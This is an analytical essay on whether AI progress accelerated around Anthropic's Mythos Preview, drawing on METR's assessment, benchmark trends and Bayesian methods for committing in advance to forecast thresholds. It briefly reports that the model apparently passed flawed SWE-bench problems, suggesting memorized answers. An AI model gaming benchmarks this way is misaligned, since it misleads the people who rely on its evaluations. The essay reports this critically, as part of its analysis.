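| Measure | Compared with | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| AECI | Anthropic's models | 5 to 7 |
| ECI, estimated from benchmarks Epoch AI uses | All developers' models | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| ECI, with a better coding test and some additions | All developers' models | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
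| AECI score converted to the ECI scale | All developers' models | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |
| Several cybersecurity tests, pooled | All developers' models | 0.75 (90th percentile 2.6) |

Most of the difference between the first row and the next three comes from the choice of models. The fourth row starts from the same Anthropic score as the first, but the lead falls from at least 5 months to 1.6 months. Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index, so one of its models could be far above its own trend but only slightly above the industry's.

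In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guessed that the benchmarks explained the gap, because Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Todd considered those skills more important for speeding up AI research, and so preferred Anthropic's index. But a reader replied that the industry-wide figure Todd cited was itself converted from Anthropic's data. A different mix of tests could not have caused the gap in that comparison.

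On individual tests, the size of the lead depends more on the choice of benchmark. Mythos Preview was ten months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software. But OpenAI had found that at least 16.4% of the test's problems were so flawed that even a perfect programmer might fail them, which would limit a fair score to about 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the flawed problems. That suggests it had memorized some answers, although Anthropic argued that memorization was not a main cause of the improvement. The lead was about three months on the newer SWE-bench Pro and just over one month on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions.

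The estimates also depend on when a model counts as released. *How good is Mythos?* dated other models by their general release, but dated Mythos Preview by its announcement, when only selected partners could use it. Four weeks later it still had no general release, and a delay that long would remove most of the industry-wide lead. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24. Using that date to measure when the capability first existed would add six weeks to the lead, though other companies also use their models internally before release.

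### Cybersecurity scores

The choice of comparison mattered just as much in cybersecurity, the subject of the most dramatic claims about Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, a test of 1,507 known software flaws, it scored 83%, while Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, scored 67%. That is a large gain, but the new score is almost exactly on the trend for all developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released within weeks, scored 82%.

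Some tests exaggerate small gains because they count only complete success. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, but Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt. The average number of steps Mythos Preview completed was only slightly above the trend. GPT-5.5 had nearly the same average and finished in 2 of 10 attempts.

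For the pooled estimate, *How good is Mythos?* fitted a trend to each test's earlier record scores, estimated how many months ahead of the trend Mythos Preview was on each test, and took the median. A median gives little weight to one or two exceptional results, so it would hide an advance limited to a narrow skill, such as turning a known flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's tests suggest a large advance in that skill. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably in a later, standardized version of the task.

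Epoch AI also reviewed the public evidence after skeptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating. The skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not have a long lead over OpenAI, but weaker evidence that progress had not sped up, because both companies could have sped up at the same time. In the pooled estimate, GPT-5.5 was about 1.4 months ahead of the earlier trend, slightly further ahead than Mythos Preview.

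### Todd's four explanations

Todd offered four explanations for Mythos Preview's lead on coding and agentic tasks. They imply different results for later models.

| Explanation | What should follow |
|---|---|
| A fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals | Later models return to the old trend, or match the industry's |
| An unusually large increase in training compute | The gain lasts, but Anthropic can't keep repeating it |
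| AI learning general agentic skills | Progress keeps speeding up on agentic tasks |
| AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive | Anthropic's progress keeps speeding up, and researchers get far more done |

Todd found the first two explanations most plausible but did not rule out any of them. A single score should barely change the best estimate of a trend. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was a much larger model. The general-skills explanation assumes that a model able to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks could also do so over several months. One reader objected that people don't develop that way, since a junior programmer who does well on tasks lasting weeks still can't lead a project lasting years.

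Todd rejected the fourth explanation mainly because it required progress to be about three times as fast as usual, and the reported productivity gains were too small for that. In February, Anthropic's researchers had said that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, at the median. Even the 4x they reported for Mythos Preview would not have doubled the overall pace by Anthropic's estimate, and Todd thought both productivity figures were probably too high. Engineers in an earlier METR study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated the true gain from Mythos Preview at about 1.6x, which Todd converted into overall progress about 1.2x as fast.

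The 4x figure was hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it ran the survey or how much it trusted the result. A gain of that size would have had radical implications, and there was almost no other direct public evidence about whether it had happened.

Todd then named five things to watch over the next three months:

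1. Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon on METR's tasks.
2. Whether the next one or two big releases were also above the ECI trend.
3. Whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its faster rate.
4. Better estimates of how much AI helps researchers.
5. Whether the price of computing power kept rising.

Todd estimated Mythos Preview's METR time horizons in advance from its score on Anthropic's index, which had tracked those horizons fairly well. The score implied an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, or six months of progress in two months. The same method gave a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, which is longer than METR's longest task, which took people 30 hours.

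### How the indicators came in

METR's first figure for Mythos Preview, in May, could not be used to test the 40-hour estimate because METR's tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Later public models did not show a sharp break on this measure. The doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November was in line with METR's January estimates, and it should have been much shorter if Mythos Preview had started a trend three times as fast.

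Anthropic's later releases gave a stronger signal on the company's own index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7x in a card for one of its smaller Haiku models. Each further model above the old trend line made a fluke a less credible explanation. However, Todd had asked about Epoch AI's index, and the change across all developers was smaller.

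Changes in revenue and computing prices, in either direction, could not distinguish well between the four explanations. Todd reported that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's 10 times. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, combined growth moves toward 10 times a year even if neither company's growth speeds up. The price of renting AI chips had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. AI that makes chips more valuable would cause such a rise, but so would a popular new coding product.

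The fourth indicator, better estimates of AI's help to researchers, produced the most important evidence. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

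METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly described an estimate just below 2, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to 2.

### METR's assessment of November 5

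METR published that review together with its main assessment of Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that details of AI development had until then come mostly from the companies themselves. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, conducted about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

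Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's judgment that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on the AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

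Across all developers, METR found an acceleration of 1.4x. It offered two explanations for the gap between this figure and Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

These results fit the apparently conflicting estimates from the spring. If the pace changed in October 2025, the faster pace had lasted about six months when Mythos Preview came out. By the formula above, a pace of 1.9x would have put the model 5.4 months (0.9 × 6) ahead of Anthropic's old trend, and a pace of 1.4x would have put it 2.4 months ahead of the industry's. The estimates in April and May were 5 to 7 months and 1 to 2 months. They differed mostly because one was about Anthropic's pace and the other was about the whole field's,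 and both were roughly right.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This counts against Todd's second explanation for the whole period, but Mythos Preview may still have gained a great deal from its size. A much larger model can be on the compute trend if training compute has been growing several-fold with each generation all along.

### What Anthropic redacted

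Readers can partly check the claim that progress doubled, because METR was able to publish AECI scores for several of Anthropic's internal models. But Anthropic redacted several important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers can't check METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

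Some of the missing evidence may have supported explanations other than AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR which explanation they favored, but it is redacted in the published quotation, which identifies it only as a non-AI factor. METR thought such factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. That is consistent with Anthropic's claim in April that human research explained the gains in Mythos Preview, though the public still hasn't seen the evidence for that claim.

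METR also disclosed limits on its review and possible conflicts of interest. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

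### A jump, a faster pace, or both

Even in November, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time step and that Anthropic had otherwise continued at its old pace. In April, a one-time step and a faster pace predicted almost the same score. A step of 5.8 points fits Mythos Preview because its size was chosen to match, while 1.9x the old pace since October 2025 predicts a score about 6 points above the old line. By October 2026, the step would still leave the best model 5.8 points above the line, but the faster pace would put it about 12 points above.

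Some of those later scores came from internal models. Companies hold back their newest models for weeks or months, so the public data lacked the scores that would best distinguish a step from a faster pace. Mowshowitz had always doubted that there was a step but thought the public models' scores could reasonably be read that way. Mowshowitz thought the internal scores ruled it out. They also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

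A jump combined with a faster pace remained possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Starting the faster slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to use the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay concluded that the pace was probably about 2x by November and closer to 1.5x for much of the year, but that the error bars were wide enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

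The combined version and METR's give similar forecasts for the next year. In 12 months, a pace of 1.9x produces about as much progress as 23 months at the old pace, and 1.63x produces about as much as 20. A step alone would produce only 12 months' worth. The two versions differ more on the cause of the gain since October 2025. If the combined version is right, part of that gain came from one larger family of models rather than from faster research.

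A different version of the idea that Anthropic was catching up also survived METR's report. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, compared the companies' separate trends on Epoch AI's ordinary index. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not double until late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that both speed-ups might have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic a year later. Nobody attributes OpenAI's earlier doubling to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it.

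This account explains why the industry-wide acceleration was smaller than Anthropic's, and it fits METR's view that non-AI factors contributed in late 2025. It implies that Anthropic will now continue at a steady, faster pace, whereas if AI is driving the acceleration, the pace should keep rising as the models improve. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to distinguish a steady pace from a gently rising one, so METR's case for AI as the main cause depends heavily on the redacted evidence.

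Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put a number on the earlier objection about experimental compute, using Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, but labor accounts for only 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concluded that allowing for growth in compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. That conclusion depends on how much research compute Anthropic added, and on whether compute bought because AI was useful counts toward AI's share.

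### Who had judged it rightly

In April, Anthropic was right that its trend had bent upward and right not to predict whether the bend would last. Todd's preferred explanations, a fluke or the effect of one training run, look weaker now because the gains continued for too long to fit either. But Todd's reason for doubting that AI had caused the jump still looks sound. Lifland and colleagues also tried a speed-up of only 1.2x for May, the figure Todd had used. Given the evidence that spring, it was reasonable to think that AI had contributed little to Mythos Preview and to leave open how much Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors.

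*How good is Mythos?* gave a good estimate of the model's lead over the industry, but it did not rule out that progress had sped up. Its ranges of −1 to 3.7 and 0.3 to 4.5 months both include the 2.4 months that a 1.4x acceleration would have produced, though they also allow for almost no acceleration.

By the autumn, it was harder to argue that AI was speeding up progress only slightly. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 had given a higher figure six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic was soon to sell shares to the public and had an interest in how its progress looked, so a forecaster had reason to discount its estimate, but not to ignore it.

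Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends partly on which version of the policy applies. The April version concerned acceleration due to AI and gave a doubling as an example. METR's estimates imply a smaller speed-up from AI, of about 1.7x. The July version, as Cotra describes it, requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already met that test, while Anthropic's filing for its share sale said only that the company "may imminently meet" it.

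## Which results should a forecaster commit in advance to being moved by?

Anthropic wrote down its threshold for faster research before knowing whether it would cross it. Forecasters can also set two kinds of threshold in advance. An evidence threshold is a result that will move the forecast by a stated amount, such as "a score above 33 hours will take me past 50%". An action threshold is a probability at which the forecaster will act differently, such as "at 40% we start the project".

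People often use a single rule, such as "if the next model reaches 24 hours, we start", that combines a judgment about what the score means with a judgment about how harmful mistakes would be. If the decision turns out badly, nobody can tell which judgment was wrong.

### Working back from a probability to a score

Bayes' rule normally takes a forecaster from a score to a probability. To set an evidence threshold, they choose the new probability first and look for the score that would produce it. The likelihood ratio they need is

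target odds / prior odds.

With normal scatter, rearranging the earlier formula for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio gives

score = midpoint + σ² × ln(likelihood ratio) / gap.

In the invented case, the two trends predict 1 and 0.5 doublings at month 4, so the gap is 0.5 and the midpoint is 0.75. With scatter of 0.75 doublings, σ² is 0.5625. The forecaster starts at 30%, or odds of 3/7.

- To reach 50%, the odds must rise to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Its logarithm is 0.847, so the score is 0.75 + 0.5625 × 0.847 / 0.5 = 1.70 doublings, or about 33 hours.
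- To fall to 15%, the odds must drop to 0.176, which takes a likelihood ratio of 0.41. Its logarithm is −0.887, so the score is 0.75 − 0.5625 × 0.887 / 0.5 = −0.25 doublings, or about 8.4 hours.

The lower threshold is below the best model's current score of 10 hours. A disappointing score of 12 hours would leave the forecaster at about 22%. Overall, the month-4 release has a 9% chance of crossing the upper threshold and a 13% chance of crossing the lower one, so it will probably cross neither. A later release would separate the trends better. This table assumes that the forecaster sees only one new score, in the month shown.

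| Month of the new score | Falls below 15% if the score is under | Rises above 50% if the score is over | Chance of one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 hours | 49 hours | 1% |
| 4 | 8.4 hours | 33 hours | 22% |
| 8 | 20 hours | 39 hours | 60% |
| 12 | 38 hours | 59 hours | 79% |

The thresholds also depend on how precisely METR can measure the new model. If its score is as uncertain as Claude Opus 4.6's, the total scatter is 1.06 doublings, and the month-4 score needed to pass 50% rises from 33 hours to 63. With the heavy-tailed Student *t* scatter, no score is high enough. Discovering this before the release is useful because someone who says "a really impressive model would convince me" may hold assumptions under which no single model could.

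Scores of 34 and 80 hours both pass the 33-hour threshold, but the first moves the forecaster to 51% and the second to 76%. The forecaster should therefore commit to the whole formula, which gives a forecast for every score, and use the thresholds to explain it to other people.

The most useful results to name in advance are likely if the thesis is true and unlikely otherwise. Milestones on the way to a distant prediction often qualify. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave about a 6% chance to Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. It faulted Anthropic for not making intermediate predictions, and worked out what progress up to 2027 would need to look like for the prediction to come true. Suppose one such milestone is certain to occur if the prediction is right and has a 20% chance if it is wrong. Reaching it would raise the probability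 of the prediction from 6% to 24%, and missing it would show that the prediction was wrong before its deadline arrived.

### A test that runs over several releases

A forecaster who checks the evidence after every release, and stops as soon as it looks strong, will sometimes stop on a run of luck. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald designed a sequential test that limits how often this happens. The forecaster chooses two error rates before starting:

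- α is the chance of accepting the fast trend when the slow one is true.
- β is the chance of accepting the slow trend when the fast one is true.

After each release, the forecaster multiplies together all the likelihood ratios so far. The forecaster accepts the fast trend if the product reaches (1 − β)/α, accepts the slow trend if it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise waits for another release.

The upper limit works because any series of scores that reaches it is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable on the fast trend as on the slow one. So if the scores have probability 1 − β of reaching the limit on the fast trend, they have probability at most α of reaching it on the slow one. The same argument, reversed, gives the lower limit. The actual error rates differ slightly from the chosen ones because the product usually overshoots a limit.

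If the forecaster sets α at 5% and β at 20%, the upper limit is 0.80/0.05 = 16 and the lower limit is 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. If both error rates were 5%, the upper limit would be 19.

The 40-hour score has a likelihood ratio of 3.0, so the test continues. At month 8 the slow trend predicts 1 doubling and the fast trend predicts 2. The new model scores 57 hours, or 2.5 doublings. The logarithm of its likelihood ratio is 1 × (2.5 − 1.5) / 0.5625 = 1.78, which makes the ratio 5.9. The product of the two ratios is 18, above the limit of 16, so the forecaster accepts the fast trend. Their probability that the fast trend is correct has risen from 30% to 89%.

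The limits don't depend on the prior, so someone who started at 5% would accept the fast trend at the same point, even though they would then give it a probability of only about 49%. A skeptic who wants to accept the trend only once they believe it should choose a smaller α.

This example also shows how the test can mislead. The 57-hour score was exactly what a one-time jump followed by the old, slow pace (a level shift) would produce. The test accepted the fast trend because its only alternative was the slow trend without a jump, and Wald's error rates hold only if one of the two hypotheses tested is true. A careful forecaster would also test the fast trend against a level shift. The month-8 score gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8 between those two, slightly favoring the level shift, so that test would continue. At month 12 both predict 80 hours, so another score then would hardly help distinguish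 them.

### Choosing when to act

The right action threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a company could start a project to prepare for the fast trend. Starting wastes $2 million if the slow trend is true, and failing to start costs $3 million if the fast trend is true. If *p* is the probability of the fast trend, starting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × 2 and waiting has one of *p* × 3. The two are equal at

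*p* = cost of acting too early / (cost of acting too early + cost of acting too late),

which is 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. By the earlier formula, the forecaster reaches 40% at a score of about 24 hours.

Acting once the thesis passes 50% is right only if acting too late and acting too early are equally bad. If acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early, the threshold is 10%, and the company should have started before the new model came out. If acting too early is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%, and the 40-hour score isn't nearly enough to justify starting. That score raises the forecaster's probability from 30% to 57%, so it changes the decision only for companies with thresholds in that range.

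The formula assumes that the company must decide now. At 30%, its better choice is not to start, which has an expected loss of $900,000. If it can wait for the month-4 score and start only if the score exceeds 24 hours, the expected loss falls to about $790,000. Waiting for that score is therefore worth about $110,000, less whatever the delay costs. If abandoning the project is also expensive, the company should set a lower probability threshold for stopping than for starting. Otherwise, a forecast that hovers around 40% could make it start and stop repeatedly.

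### Asking people what would change their minds

A conditional forecast is the probability a forecaster says they would assign to an outcome if a stated event occurred. Dividing the odds of that forecast by the odds of their current one gives the likelihood ratio they are implicitly using.

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. Progress would count as tripled if effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

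The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Participants then imagined that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. If each group's medians were one person's probabilities, these changes would imply a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and about 1 for the experts.

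Participants also imagined a score of 1.4 on RE-Bench, about the average of the best human scores on its day-long research tasks. Neither group thought this score would be very informative, since many already expected it by 2027. One participant gave it at least a 50% chance but thought developers would train for the test, perhaps unintentionally, so a high score might not reflect broad skill. A benchmark result can therefore be a poor evidence threshold when people already expect it or when it would be likely even if the thesis were false.

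METR's conclusion that month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about faster progress holds only if AI succeeds at them. Suppose both groups gave success a 25% chance. By conservation of expected evidence, failure would lower the superforecasters' forecast to about 4.7% and leave the experts' near 20%, widening the gap from 12 points to 15. Averaged over both outcomes, the gap would stay at 12. A result can be expected to narrow the gap between two groups only if they disagree about how likely it is.

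The groups remained far apart on the effects of faster progress under every condition, even assuming a tenfold acceleration. They considered four extreme events, including the world's energy consumption halving or doubling in a year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. METR called the results only suggestive because there were so few participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

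The Institute had earlier searched systematically for the most informative questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration between 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts, gave it a 20% chance, and the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would, in expectation, change their beliefs about 2100 the most.

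The expected change in one person's forecast is the size of the change after each possible answer times the probability of that answer, added up over all the answers. Suppose someone at 20% considers a question with an even chance of moving them to 22% or 18%. The expected change is 2 points. Another question has a 2% chance of moving them to 60%, and otherwise moves them to about 19.2%. Its expected change is only 1.6 points, even though one of its answers would move them 40 points. People asked "what would change your mind?" tend to name unlikely, dramatic events like the one that would produce that answer, and most of those events never happen.

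Neither side moved substantially toward the other during the collaboration, so people can agree on what would count as evidence without moving closer on the conclusion. The lack of movement doesn't show that the method failed, because the questions it produced had not yet been answered.

### When the stated conditions came true

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading generalist forecasters, to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median answers.

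| Assumed situation | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger safeguards on AI and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a fivefold increase in their estimate of the risk.

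A later survey suggests that forecasters did not adopt the higher figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after August 2025, when o3 had already passed the test. Their median risk estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even under a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. These were different people, so the survey can't show that anyone broke a commitment. Forecasters may also have had a good reason not to raise their estimates. If a capability arrives five years early, the test may have been easier than they thought, which would make passing it weaker evidence of danger than they had assumed.

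In the same survey, forecasters predicted the results of a randomized trial of whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. The median forecast was that 27% of the group with AI would complete three core tasks, against 12% of the group with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the epidemic risk. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

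Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what the risk would be if the trial were repeated with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. A list like this is more useful than a single threshold because it covers almost any result. The answers also show that forecasters saw the trial as relevant but far from decisive. On their scale, a drop in the success rate from 25% to 5% cuts the risk by a factor of 2.3. After an actual surprise of about that size, they revised their forecasts by a factor of 1.5. The comparison is rough because the scale was for newer models.

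### Kokotajlo's test in the summer of 2025

Early in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for artificial general intelligence from 2027 to 2028 after seeing Grok 3 and GPT-4.5. That spring, a reader asked whether newer models and METR's latest scores had changed his forecast. Kokotajlo replied that if time horizons were already growing faster, this would be clear by the summer, and he would move the date earlier.

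GPT-5, the main release of the summer, came out in August. Its horizon on METR's tasks at the time was about 2.3 hours, compared with 1.5 hours for o3 less than four months before. That implied a doubling time of about six months, close to the seven months of METR's original trend. By November, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, to around 2030.

On METR's revised tasks of January 2026, o3 scored 2.0 hours and GPT-5 scored 3.6, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months. The same models' scores on the earlier version of the test had implied the old, much slower pace. Two scores were also too few to make a change of pace clear by the summer, given the error in each. Kokotajlo's statement had a date and a direction, but it didn't specify how fast growth had to be, which version of the test counted, or how far the forecast would move.

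### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's policy is more specific. The July version has two routes to the threshold. One is the doubled pace of progress that Cotra described. The other, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubled pace counts only if a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration, but it can count as soon as Anthropic expects it, even if Anthropic has not yet observed it.

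In its September 1 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model's effect on the speed of its research as "in line with current trends". On November 6, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold as of October. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed it by July 15.

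Anthropic answered on November 10 in an amended filing for its share sale. It wrote that it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted the statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

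One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR (2026) had also judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Both statements are compatible with the filing, because a company's pace can double before any one model can replace its researchers.

Including expected progress lets a forecaster respond to an acceleration sooner, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. Anthropic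 could have made its expectations easier to check by giving an outside reviewer a dated numerical forecast, such as the AECI score it expected by a certain month.

The policy was weaker as a threshold for action. It includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for security threats, and test models more thoroughly for misalignment. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. After deciding it had met the threshold, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". A reader could have predicted which subjects Anthropic would work on, but not what it would do by any particular date.

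### Is commitment worth the trouble?

Few forecasters have likelihoods in mind for every possible score. They work them out when the score arrives, and by then they know which assumptions lead to which conclusion. If they record the likelihoods in advance, other people can see that they didn't choose the assumed scatter in scores to suit the result. The record doesn't strengthen the evidence, and in principle a Bayesian doesn't need one, because the posterior depends on the prior and the likelihoods, not on when they were written down.

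Publishing a simulation also partly commits a forecaster in advance, since anyone can check what it implies for a given result. But the AI Futures Project had good reason to doubt its own model after METR published an estimate to which the model had given a very low probability. A forecaster can prepare for this too, by naming in advance the results that would make them question the model instead of applying it.

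Changes to benchmarks are a more practical problem, as Kokotajlo's test showed. Defining thresholds as ratios partly solves it. The 33-hour threshold is 3.3 times the 10-hour model's score, so if METR revises its tasks and that model now scores 12 hours, the threshold becomes about 40 hours. A ratio doesn't help if the revision changes the newer model's score by a different proportion, or if the tasks are too easy to measure that model. METR considered scores above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used in the spring of 2026, so a 33-hour threshold on those tasks would have been useless. Thresholds in a company's policy can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

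The most important evidence may also be something nobody thought to list. Few forecasters could have planned for a report like METR's, and it would be foolish to ignore such a report because it wasn't on the list. A forecaster can still write down its likelihood ratio before calculating what it does to the forecast, and record that revision separately from the planned ones. If they override a planned revision, they can record both the planned probability and the one they used instead, then later compare the Brier scores. They would need records of many forecasts to learn much from this.

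The more thresholds a forecaster lists, the more likely it is that at least one will be crossed by luck. If each of 20 independent results has a 5% chance of occurring by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A forecaster who reports only the thresholds that are crossed will seem to be getting constant support for faster progress. Results that don't occur are also evidence, so the record has to include the small reductions they justify in the expected pace of progress.

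### A sample record

The forecaster in the invented case could have written this record when the 10-hour model came out. It goes further than Todd's list of things to watch after Claude Mythos Preview, because it attaches a new probability to each result. The conditions for voiding it apply equally to high and low scores, so that the forecaster can't throw out only the results they dislike.

| Item | Entry |
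|---|---|
| Thesis | The fast trend, with a doubling time of 4 months, is the true one |
| Probability today | 30% |
| Measure | METR's 50% time horizon for the first comparable public model released about 4 months from now, whether or not it sets a record |
| Version | METR's longer tasks of November 2026, with the 10-hour model scored on the same tasks |
| Assumed scatter | Normal, 0.75 doublings |
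| Upper threshold | Above 33 hours, the probability passes 50% |
| Lower threshold | Below 8.4 hours, it falls under 15% |
| New probability at other scores | 18% at 10 hours, 35% at 20, 57% at 40 and 76% at 80 |
| Action threshold | Start the project at 40%, which takes a score of about 24 hours |
| Waiting period | Revise the forecast when METR posts the score, and act 30 days later if no correction has appeared |
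| Recalculate if | The release comes early or late, METR rescores the 10-hour model, or the new score's 95% interval is wider than about fourfold |
| Void if | METR withdraws the score, someone finds a serious fault in the test, or no score appears within six months of release |
| Unlisted evidence | Write down its likelihood ratio before calculating its effect, and record it separately |

When METR posts the 40-hour score, the forecaster changes the probability to 57%, and the company prepares to start the project. If the score's interval is as wide as Claude Opus 4.6's, the recalculated probability is 43%, which is still high enough to start.

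## Do people revise their probabilities too much or too little?

The forecaster in the invented case moved from 30% to 57% because they had worked out the 57% months earlier. Most people revise their beliefs by feel. Psychologists and economists have compared such revisions with Bayes' rule since the 1960s, and have found that people move too far in some settings and not far enough in others. Which error people make depends on how strong the evidence is, how reliable it is, and what question they are answering.

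### Bags of poker chips

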